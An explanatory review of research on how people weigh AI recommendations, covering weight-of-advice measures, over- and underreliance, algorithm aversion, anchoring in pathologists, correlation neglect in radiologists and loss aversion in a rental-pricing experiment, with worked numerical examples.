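# Cognitive biases in human decisions aided by AI recommendations, and whether explanations correct them

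## What does it mean to be biased in using AI advice?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system supplies an estimate, a forecast or a proposed choice, and a person makes the final decision. For example, hospital software marks a scan as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A rental website suggests $130 a night for a flat, and the owner sets the price. Researchers call the system's output AI advice or an AI recommendation, and a final decision that departs from it an override.

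When an AI system gives advice, a person makes the final decision because the system makes mistakes and because people often know things that the system has no record of. This arrangement only helps if the person uses the advice well. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how people weigh AI advice, and they often report that people take shortcuts and err in a consistent direction. Whether a particular use of advice counts as biased depends on how that use is measured and what it is compared with.

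### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow a design called the judge-advisor system, which the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is the participant who decides. The "advisor" was originally another person. A typical round runs like this:

1. The participant sees a problem, such as the description of a flat.
2. The participant writes down a first estimate of the answer.
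3. The advisor's estimate appears, sometimes with an explanation.
4. The participant gives a final estimate, which may simply repeat the first.

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) lists estimating the calories in a dish, the date of a historical event and the distance between two cities as typical tasks. The answers are numbers, so an experimenter can measure exactly how far a participant moved. The design also works for choices. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), a machine-learning model gave the advice and participants chose between two options. They saw the model's advice only when it contradicted their first choice, because in a trial run with ten students nobody changed an answer that the model agreed with.

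Some experiments skip the first estimate and show the problem and the advice together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used the two-step sequence and four used the simultaneous version (a few used both). The simultaneous version is closer to a job in which the recommendation is already on the screen when the person opens the case, but researchers can't tell what the person would have decided alone.

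In this literature, an explanation is information about why the system made its recommendation. Weighted factors show how much each input raised or lowered the estimate, such as $25 up for the balcony and $15 down for the distance to the station. Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, such as four nearby flats and their prices. A contrasting case shows what change would have altered the recommendation, for instance that a second bedroom would have brought it to $165. Stated confidence is a probability or a range, such as $115 to $145. Experimenters often treat it as an explanation, although strictly it shows how certain the estimate is, not why the system made it. A written rationale gives reasons for the recommendation in ordinary prose, and is now usually written by a language model.

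### Heuristics and biases

The vocabulary of shortcuts comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A heuristic is a simple rule that replaces a full weighing of the evidence. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example that people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, since distant objects do look more blurred, but it makes objects seem too far away on hazy days and too near on clear ones. These errors are systematic, so an observer who knows the weather can predict their direction. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard.

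Their best-known demonstrations concern probability. In one, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high for the participants told there were 70 engineers, but both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. They judged by how much the sketch resembled their picture of an engineer and ignored the make-up of the group. The same article describes another heuristic, adjustment from a starting number, which leads to anchoring (staying too close to a number seen or formed earlier).

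Tversky and Kahneman wrote that heuristics are in general "quite useful". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has defended them much more strongly. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reported a comparison across 20 prediction problems, one of which was to tell which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. One simple rule, tallying, counts the clues favoring each option and gives them all equal weight. Another, take-the-best, checks the clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that separates the two options. On cases not used to fit the models, both rules predicted better on average than multiple regression, the standard statistical method that calculates a weight for every clue. Regression had fitted chance patterns in its sample along with the real one. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, against 7.7 for the other two methods.

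Simple rules are not better everywhere. Tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the data are few and the clues overlap, and for Gigerenzer and Brighton the main question is where each rule works. With AI advice, "go with the software unless something looks odd" is a heuristic, but it may also be an excellent policy for a beginner with good software, so using a shortcut does not by itself show that someone is making a mistake.

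The AI can be biased too. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in women. A model that learns from doctors' records can repeat the pattern. This kind of bias is an error in the advice, while cognitive bias is an error in how people use it. The two errors can add up or partly cancel.

### Biased by what standard?

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, reviewed decades of psychology and found "bias" used to mean systematic inaccuracy, plain error, selective attention, or merely a preference for one response. Many of the social psychology studies they reviewed did not specify a standard of correct judgment. For decisions made with AI advice, there are three serious candidates for that standard, and they can conflict.

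One way to measure bias is against the true outcome. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average and the true value, so an owner whose price estimates are $5 too high on average has a bias of $5. A biased judge can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. The usual measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, equals the squared bias plus the variance (the scatter of the estimates around their own average). Suppose this owner's estimates have a variance of 36, while a neighbour's have no bias and a variance of 100. The owner's mean squared error is 25 + 36 = 61, which is lower than the neighbour's 100.

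Another standard asks what the person should have believed on the evidence available at the time. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, supplies the answer. Take a doctor who thinks, before looking at the software, that a patient has a 20% chance of a disease. The software flags 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who do not. Among 100 such patients, 16 of the 20 ill ones get a flag, and so do 16 of the 80 healthy ones. A flag should therefore move the doctor from 20% to 50%. A doctor who ends at 80% has forgotten how uncommon the disease was, and one who ends at 30% has taken too little from the flag. Neither verdict changes when the test results come back. (The sum assumes that the software adds evidence that the doctor has not already counted. Counting shared evidence twice is a mistake called correlation neglect.)

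Experiments have found seemingly opposite departures from Bayes' rule. In the 1960s psychologists drew coloured chips from bags and asked participants which bag the chips came from. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as conservatism. The engineers and lawyers experiment seems to show people revising too far. Hahn and Harris point out that giving too little weight to the starting probability can produce both patterns, because people then revise too far when the condition is rare and not far enough when it is common. An experimenter who tests only rare conditions will see only the excessive revision and may misidentify the bias.

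The remaining standard is the person's own goals. Suppose the software does not flag the patient. Out of 100 patients, it leaves 4 ill ones and 64 healthy ones unflagged, so the chance of disease is now 1 in 17, or about 6%. A doctor who regards a missed case as 20 times as bad as a needless test should order the test whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 21. This doctor should therefore override the software, even though it is right about 16 of every 17 unflagged patients. Hahn and Harris make the same point with mammograms. A looser threshold for concern catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for further examination, and the best threshold depends on how common the cancer is and how bad each kind of mistake is.

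They add that experimenters rarely establish what participants believe about either of those things, which weakens many claims of irrationality. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, is hard to classify as a bias for the same reason: it may be part of what a person wants, not a mistake about how to get it.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure of how much a person used the advice is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moved:

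weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The owner of the flat first thinks of $150 a night. The website recommends $130, and the owner settles on $138. The owner has moved $12 of the $20 towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.6. The weight is 0 when a person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it in full.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the model's may come from a large revision or from a first guess that was already close. If the model estimates $130, an owner who goes from $150 to $132 has a weight of 0.9, while one who goes from $133 to $132 has a weight of about 0.33.

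The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio is also unstable when the two numbers are close, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, an owner who starts at $131, sees advice of $130 and settles on $126 gets a weight of 5, although this is hardly following the advice.

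Advice can influence people even when they don't change their estimates. In six experiments reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people often kept their first estimate when the advice was near it, but became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, but their weight of advice was zero because their estimate had not changed. An experiment that withholds advice whenever it agrees with the participant cannot detect this effect.

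Whether a weight of 0.6 is too high depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the advisor. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the best weight for a simple case in which the two estimates are independent and neither is biased. The weight on the advice should equal the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, it is 0.75. A weight of 0.6 is right for an owner whose error variance is one and a half times the website's. It is too high for a more accurate owner, such as one who knows the street well enough to estimate better than the website, and too low for a less accurate one, such as a newcomer to the city.

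*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. The 37% is below the 50% that would be appropriate if participant and advisor were equally reliable. But any particular participant may have known more than the advisor, so the average does not show that they gave the advice too little weight.

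### Overreliance and underreliance

For choices with a right answer, researchers count cases of appropriate and inappropriate reliance instead of measuring distances. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude towards the system, from reliance, what the person does with its advice. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and overrides incorrect advice.

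| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

How often a person follows an AI's recommendations does not by itself show whether they rely on it too much or too little. If someone follows the AI in 90 cases out of 100 and it is right in only 60, they followed at least 30 wrong recommendations and rely on it far too much. If the AI is right in 90, the person may have followed every correct recommendation and overridden every wrong one, or they may have followed all ten wrong recommendations and overridden ten correct ones. In a yes-or-no task, the first pattern gives 100 correct decisions and the second gives 80, fewer than the 90 they would get by always following the AI.

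So even the AI's overall accuracy only narrows the possibilities, and the experimenter has to look case by case. It again helps to record the person's answer before they see the advice, because someone who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sorts cases by whether the first answer or the AI was right, and by whether the person then switched. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns such counts into two ratios. Among cases where the AI was right and the first answer was wrong, reliance on the AI is the share in which the person switched. Among cases where the AI was wrong and the first answer was right, self-reliance is the share in which the person kept that answer. Someone who always switches scores 1 on reliance on the AI and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse, so scoring high on both requires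 telling good advice from bad.

Many useful answers, such as a draft report, are neither simply right nor simply wrong. For these, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's answer with the one the person would have reached alone and classes it as better, similar or worse. Other researchers, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), don't count individual cases and instead check whether the person and AI together beat the person alone. That comparison is useful, but it is a poor test of judgment. Someone who is right 70% of the time and blindly copies an AI that is right 90% of the time improves by 20 percentage points without evaluating any of the AI's answers.

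Overreliance also differs from automation bias, though writers often conflate them. Automation bias means favouring an automated suggestion over available contrary evidence. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Overreliance is only the number of wrong recommendations a person follows. A pharmacist who follows 100 software recommendations, of which 95 are right, and cannot spot the five errors overrelies five times but shows no automation bias. The pharmacist would show automation bias by dispensing the drug to one of those five patients despite having the patient's file open with the allergy listed.

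## How do people combine their own estimate with the AI's?

Psychologists first asked whether people like or dislike advice from algorithms, and two well-known papers gave opposite answers. Later researchers asked whether people give advice the weight it deserves, which they often do not.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, had participants watch a statistical model make forecasts and then choose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" to mean rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same or worse advice from a person.

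*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the reverse. In the standard two-step design, participants moved further towards the same number if they believed it came from an algorithm than if they believed it came from people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) put the mean weight of advice in these experiments at about 0.45, compared with roughly 0.3 in older research on human advisors.

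The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants had watched the model err and had to choose between it and a person, while Logg's had seen no errors and could mix the advice with their own estimate in any proportion. Later work found that people resist algorithms more on tasks that seem subjective. In a follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly.

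Recent experiments don't show a general preference for AI or human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants made forecasts with advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The estimated weight they gave the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. But the 95% confidence interval for the human expert ran from 0.37 to 0.71, so the data don't establish that the enterprise AI had more influence than the expert.

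Doctors in Denmark were more sceptical. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each physician gave a diagnosis. Some then saw an AI prediction and others saw the result of a dipstick, the paper strip that doctors routinely use to test urine, and all could revise their diagnosis. The AI and the dipstick were equally accurate, yet physicians revised their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. This isn't strictly algorithm aversion, because the AI was compared with a familiar test, not a person. The physicians who ignored the AI also used less technology in their clinics, although their clinical practice and prescribing were otherwise similar.

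People's ratings of an AI's advice are also a poor guide to how much they use it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then rank them again. Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its advice less correct, but moved more towards its ranking. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favorably when it was labeled as AI advice, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

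### Anchoring on one's own number and on the AI's

Someone who makes an estimate and then sees advice has two numbers that could anchor them. The flat owner who started at $150 and then saw the website's $130 might settle on $147 because the first figure still feels right. An owner who saw the $130 before thinking about the price might start from there and settle on $133. Anchoring on their own number makes people underuse the advice, and anchoring on the AI's number makes them overuse it. Because the order matters, some designers withhold the advice until the person has given an estimate.

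Anchoring is hard to distinguish from sensible use of advice. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations, the anchor was irrelevant, so any movement towards it was a mistake. An AI's estimate usually contains useful information, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. To demonstrate anchoring, an experimenter has to show that people move towards the AI's estimate more than its accuracy justifies.

Rosbach and colleagues tried to measure this pull among experts. Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, because genetic tests of the tumor need a minimum percentage to work reliably. They usually do it by eye, and their answers vary a lot. The 28 participants, nearly all of them practising pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 images. At least two weeks later they did so again while seeing an AI's estimate. In each round, half the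 images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The mean weight of advice was 0.51, on a modified version of the measure:

modified weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. This keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it treats a move away from the advice as partial agreement. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist then says 30%. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, and the negative sign shows a move away from the advice. The modified weight is 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25. People also tend to give slightly different answers when they see the same image two weeks later, and the measure treats this variation as influence from the AI. The 0.51 is therefore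 probably somewhat too high.

Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression, which does take direction into account. It produced a weight of 0.55 on the pathologist's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The balance shifted when there was a countdown:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
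| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the shift as stronger anchoring under time pressure. But the countdown also made the pathologists' own estimates worse, which is a reason to give advice more weight. Bednarik and Schultze's formula for the best weight, which depends on the error variances of judge and advisor, gives a rough idea of how much more. The pathologists' average error without AI rose by 13%, which corresponds to a rise of about 27% in error variance. If 0.41 was the right weight without a countdown, the right weight with one was about 0.47, almost exactly the weight they gave it. A larger weight under time pressure is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bias. The calculation doesn't prove that the pathologists were right, because it assumes independent errors and an AI that was equally accurate on both halves of the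 images.

The individual errors are better evidence of harm. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), a pathologist who had been right alone became wrong when the AI was wrong. In 29 others, correct advice fixed a mistake. So at this threshold the AI introduced more errors than it removed, even though it reduced the average error. The harmful reversals happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but their average error was 27.79 percentage points with it and 19.42 without. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

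The pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, although less than when it was closer. Some movement was reasonable because they could not be sure which estimates were wrong, and the lower weight they gave to the worse estimates suggests that they could partly tell. More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, as did those who had felt more confident working alone.

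### Naive advice weighting

People can give an algorithm's advice the right weight on average and still give it the wrong weight in most individual cases. When a person has information that the algorithm lacks, the right weight depends on how much that information matters in each case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people instead give the advice a nearly constant weight, a pattern the researchers call naive advice weighting. As *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarizes the result, people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

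Take the owner of the flat again. The website is good at pricing flats in ordinary weeks, and the owner always guesses $20 too high. But the owner knows about a local festival that adds $60 to what visitors will pay, and the website has no record of it. In both weeks the owner goes halfway between the two figures:

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | $130 | $190 |
| Website's recommendation | $130 | $130 |
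| Owner's first estimate | $150 | $210 |
| Owner's final price | $140 | $170 |
| Weight the owner gives the advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best weight | 1 | 0.25 |

The owner relies too little on the website in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week, and the second error is larger. An experimenter who looked only at averages would miss it. They would compare the owner's weight of 0.5 on the website with the best weight of 0.625 and conclude that the owner was slightly too stubborn.

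Part of the problem is that averaging is the wrong operation. Going halfway to the website's price corrects half of the owner's $20 error but also removes half of the $60 for the festival. An owner who started from the website's $130 and added $60 would get the right answer.

Something similar seems to happen in radiology. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Without AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's prediction, this relationship reversed, and they did worst in the cases where the history should have helped most. Some reduction in the history's value is expected, since new information is worth less to someone who already has a good prediction.

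### Counting the same evidence twice

Evidence that the person and the AI share creates a different problem, correlation neglect, in which the person counts the shared part twice.

For example, a surveyor might value a house in units of $10,000 above or below the street's average. Before the inspection, the surveyor's best guess is 0, with a variance of 1. The inspection suggests a value of 2, with an error variance of 1. An AI then reads the surveyor's notes and also reports 2.

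The correct estimate weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The AI has added nothing, so there are two pieces of evidence, each with a precision of 1:

(1 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 1) = 1

A surveyor who treats the AI's report as a second, independent inspection gets a different answer:

(1 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 4/3

The surveyor values the house about $3,300 higher than the evidence supports. If the inspection had suggested −2, the surveyor would have undervalued it by the same amount. So double counting makes estimates too extreme, rather than consistently too high or too low.

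To compare the average error over many houses, let Y be the true value and e the inspection error, so that the inspection reading is Y + e. The correct estimate is half of this reading, and its error is −Y/2 + e/2. Since Y and e both have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50. Double counting uses two-thirds of the reading, so the error is −Y/3 + 2e/3 and the expected squared error is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56. The surveyor also becomes overconfident, because double counting treats the evidence as three independent pieces, which would give an expected squared error of only 0.33.

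The overconfidence can be much worse with rare events. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags based on independent evidence mean an 83.1% chance. A doctor who neglects correlation will put the chance at 83.1% even when the AI has only repeated the doctor's own evidence and the true chance is still 6.5%.

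### When the team does worse than either member

Real AIs rarely repeat exactly what the person knows, so Amin and colleagues built a model in which the overlap can vary. There is a large pool of independent clues about the answer. The person has some of them and the AI has some of them, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but treats them as independent. The expected squared error of the person's final estimate is then:

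1/T + 2 × overlap × (AI's precision) / T²

Here T is the sum of the precisions of the starting guess, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. The first term is the error the person would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. In the surveyor's case T is 3 and the overlap is 1, which gives 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 again.

In the following table, all three precisions are 1 and the overlap varies. The person alone and the AI alone then each have an expected squared error of 0.50.

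| Overlap | Person combines the evidence correctly | Person counts shared evidence twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

At 50% overlap, double counting does very little harm. Above 75%, the person and the AI would each do better alone than together.

Amin and colleagues show that if the overlap is below 50%, AI advice always helps on average, even for someone who double counts. Above 50%, it helps only if the AI is accurate enough for its new information to outweigh the double counting. The team does worse than both the person alone and the AI alone only when the overlap is high and the AI is about as accurate as the person. With an overlap of 85% and the other precisions still at 1, this happens when the AI's precision is between about 0.9 and 1.2. With a much weaker AI, the team does worse than the person alone but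 better than the AI alone. A much stronger AI does better alone than with a person who double counts.

If a person combined the evidence correctly, extra information could never make their decisions worse on average. Any harm in this model therefore comes from how the person uses the advice.

Double counting matters less in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the surveyor must say whether a house has damp, starts out thinking it is as likely as not, and then finds evidence that makes it 70% likely. Counting this evidence twice raises the figure to 84%, but the answer is "yes" either way. Double counting does harm when the AI repeats only part of what the person knows. If the surveyor has three equally strong clues, one for damp and two against, and the AI repeats the one for damp, counting it twice makes the evidence look evenly balanced when it actually points to no damp.

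Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), from the same mostly MIT-based research group, worked out this case in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Their formulas imply that a person who fully neglects correlation can be less accurate with the AI than without it, but that the pair is always at least as accurate as its less accurate member. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about this research, states that such a team will perform worse than either would alone. That can be true of numerical estimates, as in Amin and colleagues' model, but it doesn't follow from the model of yes-or-no decisions.

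### Why some distrust can help

Giving the AI less weight reduces the error from counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the surveyor doesn't notice that the AI has only repeated the inspection, but distrusts AI and gives its report half the usual weight. The estimate is then (2 + 0.5 × 2) / 2.5 = 1.2, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than the 4/3 that full weight gives. The expected squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.52.

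The same suspicion increases error if the AI has made its own independent inspection, because it discounts new evidence along with old. The expected squared error is 0.33 at full weight and 0.36 at half weight.

Kong and colleagues model trust as a number that multiplies the AI's evidence, with 1 for full trust. At full trust, a weak AI can make a double-counting person less accurate whenever the overlap is above 50%. At a trust of 0.5, this can happen only above 75%. But a distrustful person also makes less use of a strong AI, so the point at which the AI would do better alone comes sooner. The best level of trust depends on the person and the AI.

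The loss in accuracy from trusting the AI too much can be small. By their formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, advised by an AI that is right 69% of the time and has a 90% overlap, falls to 75.3% at full trust and 75.9% at half trust.

### Do people really behave like this?

The models make the strong assumptions that people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, and that all clues are equally easy to combine. The simplest version also assumes that people ignore the overlap completely. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, who showed that people do neglect correlation when they combine information from several sources. Huang and colleagues found the same neglect among the Danish physicians, who were shown both the AI's prediction and a signal that added nothing to it. Together with other mistakes in interpreting the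 AI, this neglect led the physicians to prescribe more antibiotics.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 227 professional radiologists that used the records of 324 patients who had had a chest X-ray. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Agarwal and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.

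The experiment used three designs because each has a weakness. In the first, radiologists assessed different patients in each condition, which avoids any effect of memory but doesn't allow a comparison of how the same radiologist assesses the same patient with and without AI. In the second, they assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, they assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated assessments also made it possible to test whether anchoring on the AI's prediction lasts. Radiologists moved towards the prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

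In one study, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their probability estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was very confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, while reducing the accuracy of those who were confident. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' assessments, which shows that they had useful information that the AI lacked.

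Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists with someone who updates by Bayes' rule. In the model that fitted best, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Only the second error can explain why advice made some assessments worse, because a person who makes only the first still gains from the advice, just less than they could.

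This is good evidence for correlation neglect among experts, with some limits. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was an academic system from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Averages also hide differences between people. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that how much radiologists gain from AI depends partly on their ability and on how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

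Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and very few should go to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

Kong and colleagues tested their own model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then talked to one of two language models, both far behind current ones, and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers who used GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone would have reached 88%. Workers who used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, about the same as the model alone (78.7%).

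The estimated level of trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight that would be optimal under the model. This figure may overstate their distrust, because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, while each worker saw only one conversation. Workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. In a simulation, a rule that followed it in 92% raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The equivalent rule for Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

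The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, but didn't show how far workers allowed for the overlap. The overlap was small, at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning. At the workers' level of trust, double counting could make AI advice harmful only if the overlap exceeded 86%. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray probably share much more of their evidence than an online worker and a language model answering a physics question. This may be one reason why AI advice helped the workers so much but, on average, didn't help the radiologists. Another is that the workers started out much less accurate than the AI, so they had far more to gain.

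## Do people treat advice to raise a number differently from advice to lower it?

Models of how people combine estimates usually treat advice the same way whether the AI's number is higher or lower than the person's own. In these models, a flat owner who moves halfway towards the website's suggested price does so whether that means raising the price or lowering it. But owners may dislike a suggestion to lower their price by $20 more than they like a suggestion to raise it by $20. In one experiment, people were less willing to follow advice to lower a price, even though the lower price would have earned them more on average. The usual explanation is loss aversion, but it accounts for this result only if another assumption is added.

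### The rental-price experiment

Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, had 363 university business students play hosts on a fictitious rental website modeled on Airbnb. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, an article from the school where most of the researchers work, describes the procedure:

1. The students learned that similar units had rented successfully at prices between $110 and $170.
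2. Each student chose a first price.
3. A human or AI advisor recommended a different price, based on current market factors.
4. The student could ask the advisor for an explanation.
5. The student set a final price.

One group of students received advice to lower their first price, and the other to raise it. Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue, which is the price multiplied by the chance of renting the unit. A student trying to maximize average earnings should therefore have followed the advice in either direction. Because the advice was always good, the experiment could detect underreliance but not overreliance.

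Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price than advice to raise it. This difference was smaller when the advisor was an AI. Jenkin and colleagues call a recommendation to charge less a "loss anomaly" because the student did not expect it and it lowers the price. About half the students asked for an explanation, but asking had little effect on whether they followed the advice.

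### Does loss aversion explain the result?

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles, which found that people on average weigh a loss between 1.8 and 2.1 times as heavily as an equal gain. So a host should feel a $20 loss about as strongly as a $40 gain.

It seems obvious that such a host would resist a price cut. But a price increase also involves a loss, because it lowers the chance of renting the unit. To see which loss matters more, suppose the chances are as follows. (These numbers are invented and do not come from the experiment.)

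| Price | Chance of renting | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 0.8 | $88 |
| $130 | 0.7 | $91 |
| $150 | 0.5 | $75 |

The advisor recommends $130, the best of the three prices. One host started at $150 and has to lower the price, and another started at $110 and has to raise it. Each host's expected gain is the change in price times the old chance of renting, plus the new price times the change in the chance of renting.

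For the host who comes down from $150:

- price part: −$20 × 0.5 = −$10
- chance part: +0.2 × $130 = +$26

For the host who goes up from $110:

- price part: +$20 × 0.8 = +$16
- chance part: −0.1 × $130 = −$13

The host who cuts the price gains $16 in expected revenue and the host who raises it gains $3, so both should follow the advice. The next table shows how hosts who weigh the parts differently would value the two moves. A positive total means the host accepts the advice.

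| How the host weighs the parts | Cut from $150 to $130 | Rise from $110 to $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | −10 + 26 = +16 | +16 − 13 = +3 |
| Losses count double | −20 + 26 = +6 | +16 − 26 = −10 |
| Losses count double, changes in chance count half | −20 + 13 = −7 | +16 − 13 = +3 |
| Losses count normally, changes in chance count a quarter | −10 + 6.5 = −3.5 | +16 − 3.25 = +12.75 |

A host influenced only by loss aversion would refuse the increase and accept the cut, the opposite of what the students tended to do. Loss aversion makes any move that contains a loss less attractive, and here the increase loses more in chance ($13) than the cut loses in price ($10). With other numbers, the host could refuse both moves or accept both. Loss aversion therefore gives people a general reason to stay where they are, but not to dislike going down more than going up.

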